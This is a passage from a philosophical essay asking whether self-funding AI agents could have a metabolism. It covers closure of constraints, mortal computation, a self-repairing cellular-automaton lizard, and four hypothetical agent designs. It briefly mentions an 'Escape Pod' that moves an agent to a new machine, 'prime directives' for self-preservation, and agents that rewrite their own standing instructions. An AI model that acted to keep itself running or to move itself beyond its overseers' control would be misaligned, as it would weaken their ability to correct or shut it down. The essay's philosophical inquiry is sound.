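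Nave objects that playing the game does nothing to secure the robot's electricity, and that the robot and the ball stay intact when play stops. A self-funding agent does better on the first point, since its work pays for the power it uses. But metabolism is about the upkeep of parts, and the agent's parts are as stable as the robot's.

Nave therefore prefers a stricter condition, closure of constraints, which she takes from the theorists Maël Montévil, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno. A constraint directs a process without being altered by it, at least over the time the process takes. The cylinder of a steam engine is a constraint because it makes expanding gas push in one direction. Enzymes and membranes are constraints in a cell. A set of constraints is closed when each one depends on at least one other in the set and at least one other depends on it.

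A cell's constraints direct energy and matter into rebuilding themselves. An agent's computation doesn't rebuild the weights and chips that direct it, so the agent is more like a steam engine. Nave doesn't require amino acids, and she allows that metabolism might be possible at scales larger than molecules, so the condition is hard to dismiss as a prejudice in favor of biology.

Some supporters of the free energy principle seem to think something similar is needed. *A Tale of Two Principles* proposes a "relational" version to complement the original and connects it with closure of constraints. An account that combined the two would probably exclude the agent that rents its computation, even if nothing ever surprised that agent.

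### Computers that lose what they know

Other researchers would still pursue lifelike machines but change the hardware. *Mortal Computation* (Ororbia and Friston, 2023) develops an idea that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton named the year before. A mortal program is inseparable from the device it runs on, so whatever it has learned disappears when the device fails. Ordinary software is immortal in the sense that people can copy it to another computer.

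Part of the motive is to save energy. Moving data between a separate memory and a processor uses nearly 100 times as much power as the arithmetic on that data, and a chip that calculates inside its own memory avoids this transfer. Ororbia and Friston also argue that intelligence is closely connected to surviving in an environment that could destroy you.

Mortal hardware would change a self-funding agent substantially. Sami and uro could no longer share a set of weights, and no Escape Pod could carry an agent to a new machine. But something can be easy to lose without having a metabolism. A painting is mortal in this sense, since whatever is unique about it is lost if it burns, but it doesn't repair itself.

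Ororbia's contribution to *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) comes closer, because it calls for structures capable of change and repair. It also calls for "prime directives", such as preserving the system's identity and organization. Repair would bring a machine nearer to metabolism than such a directive would, because a designer can instruct any program to preserve itself.

Mortality can also be a purely formal property. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) calls agents mortal if they face states they cannot recover from. A simulation can represent such a state as an inability to act. Many self-funding agents don't meet even this definition, because a deposit will revive them. *Synthetic Linguistic Agency* reports a similar distinction by Christov-Moore and colleagues, who count a transition as mortal only if no external reset can restore the agent. *Synthetic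 Linguistic Agency* also acknowledges that self-production, closure and norms generated by the system's own organization would be a stronger achievement than precariousness that engineers build in.

### A lizard that grows back

In *Structured Fluctuations and the Information Dynamics of Self-Maintenance* (2026), Atsushi Masumori, Hiroki Sato and Takashi Ikegami claim to have found something like precariousness in software. They studied a picture of a lizard that grows from a single live square on a grid. Each square contains 16 numbers, four of which set its color and transparency. A small neural network with about 8,000 weights updates each square using the numbers in that square and its eight neighbors. The lizard is complete within about 50 steps and has roughly 500 live squares. If someone blanks out part of it, the rest grows the missing part back.

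The numbers keep fluctuating slightly after the lizard reaches its final shape. To test whether these fluctuations matter, the researchers damaged the lizard, then blocked small changes, but not large ones, in all squares beyond a certain distance from the wound. The lizard recovered significantly less well, even when the unblocked area contained about 74 percent of the live squares. Small changes far from the wound evidently helped heal it. The researchers call this "an empirical analogue of precariousness".

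It is good evidence that the fluctuations help with repair, but precariousness concerns what happens to a system when its activity stops. The lizard's squares change according to

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + \Delta s_t$$

where s is a square's set of numbers and Δs is the change that the network calculates. If every change is zero, each square keeps the numbers it had, so a lizard whose activity stopped completely would stay on the screen as a perfect lizard. Blocking only some changes might distort it over time, but the suppression experiment measured how well a damaged lizard healed, not whether an undamaged one fell apart. A cell that stopped all its activity at room temperature wouldn't keep its shape for long.

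The lizard also does nothing to maintain the network that updates it. In Beer and Di Paolo's terms, the network is hardwired and only the lizard's pattern is emergent. But the lizard can regrow lost parts, which a typical self-funding agent can't do. If someone erased a third of sami's files, the remaining files wouldn't grow them back.

### Four ways to build an agent

A machine would need a different relationship with its hardware to do better on these tests. The table compares four hypothetical agents: one that rents its computation, one that owns its hardware, one that owns and repairs it, and one whose parts decay unless its own activity remakes them. Its columns are based on Boden's two stricter senses of metabolism, Jonas's needful freedom, the closure and precariousness that Di Paolo and Thompson require, and Thompson's sense-making.

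| Design | Energy reserve | Builds and maintains its body | Must renew its matter | Closed and precarious | Norms of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rents computation | No | No | No | No | No |
| Owns its hardware | Yes, with a battery | No | No | No | No |
| Repairs its hardware | Yes, with a battery | Partly, using ready-made parts | Partly, while it runs | Arguably, over years | Doubtful |
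| Has decaying parts that it remakes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is also adaptive |

The agent that rents computation depends on energy, which satisfies only Boden's weakest sense of metabolism. Better software wouldn't change this. *Dalek* (2026) presents a program that keeps its own record of what belongs to it and which changes it may make. It can replace its language model, survive a restart and produce offspring that it distinguishes from itself. But all of this is relative to a "host contract", so the design assumes a host machine. The program could identify itself reliably and still depend on other people to keep its computer working.

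Owning the computer makes no physical difference by itself, but an owner can add a battery. If the agent's server draws 300 watts and its battery holds 10 kilowatt-hours, the agent can run without outside power for

$$\frac{10\ \text{kWh}}{0.3\ \text{kW}} \approx 33\ \text{hours}$$

How long an agent can run on a battery doesn't depend on anyone's prices, unlike how long it can run on its money. With solar panels, the agent could recharge the battery itself and would meet Boden's second sense of metabolism as well as Grey Walter's tortoises did. It still wouldn't meet the stricter tests. Nave points out that a solar panel that tracks the sun gathers energy but doesn't disintegrate if it fails to, and a server with a flat battery also stays intact.

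Suppose the agent also controls two robot arms that replace the server's worn-out fans and disks and service each other. The arms stop at once without the server, and the server breaks down after some years without the arms. This design seems to satisfy the definition of a closed and precarious network. It is also the first of these designs in which the agent would still have to act to stay in existence if electricity were free, because the fans would continue to wear out.

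This agent is a hard case, and someone could reasonably call it a crude analogue of metabolism. The main reservation is that a factory makes its new parts and the agent only installs them. Jonas would also notice that its owner could switch everything off, leave it in a dry warehouse for a few years and start it again. Like his stored torpedo, it would need almost nothing in storage, whereas an organism normally needs new material for as long as it lives.

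The last design removes both reservations. Its parts would break down within days or weeks, and it would make new ones from raw materials, including new parts for the equipment that makes them. The decay would have to come from the same properties that make the parts useful. For example, the agent's memory might be a material soft enough to change shape as the agent learns, and that softness would also make it gradually lose its shape. A timer that destroyed a disk every Friday wouldn't be enough, because it would only be a halt rule built into the hardware. If the agent could also detect that its raw materials were running low and respond in time, its need for more would be a good candidate for a norm of the agent's own.

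Nave doubts that anyone could build such a thing. In the podcast interview *BI 242 Kathryn Nave* (Brain Inspired, 2026), she argues that engineers can assemble a machine one part at a time because the finished parts stay intact while they make the others. An organism's parts depend on one another from the start, so the first would fall apart while they worked on the second. She concludes that the only way to get an organism may be to begin with a primitive cell and wait billions of years.

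That conclusion is probably too strong. Fertility clinics keep embryos intact for decades by freezing them, and builders might likewise keep a machine too cold to decay while they assembled it, then warm it up. Getting all its processes to start in step would still be extremely difficult. Nave also says in the interview that an AI system can't change its own objective, but this is less convincing for agents that rewrite their standing instructions or could pay for further training.

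A functionalist may ask why anyone should want an agent whose parts decay, and for most purposes there is no reason to. Such an agent would spend much of its income on replacing those parts, while one that rents computation can spend nearly all of its income on its work. Durable parts are a sensible way to avoid needing a metabolism, and an agent isn't defective for having them.

The agent with decaying parts could still sell essays, as sami did, and buy raw materials with the proceeds. The money would play the same role as the wages a person spends on bread, and the agent's metabolism would be the process that turned those materials into new parts.
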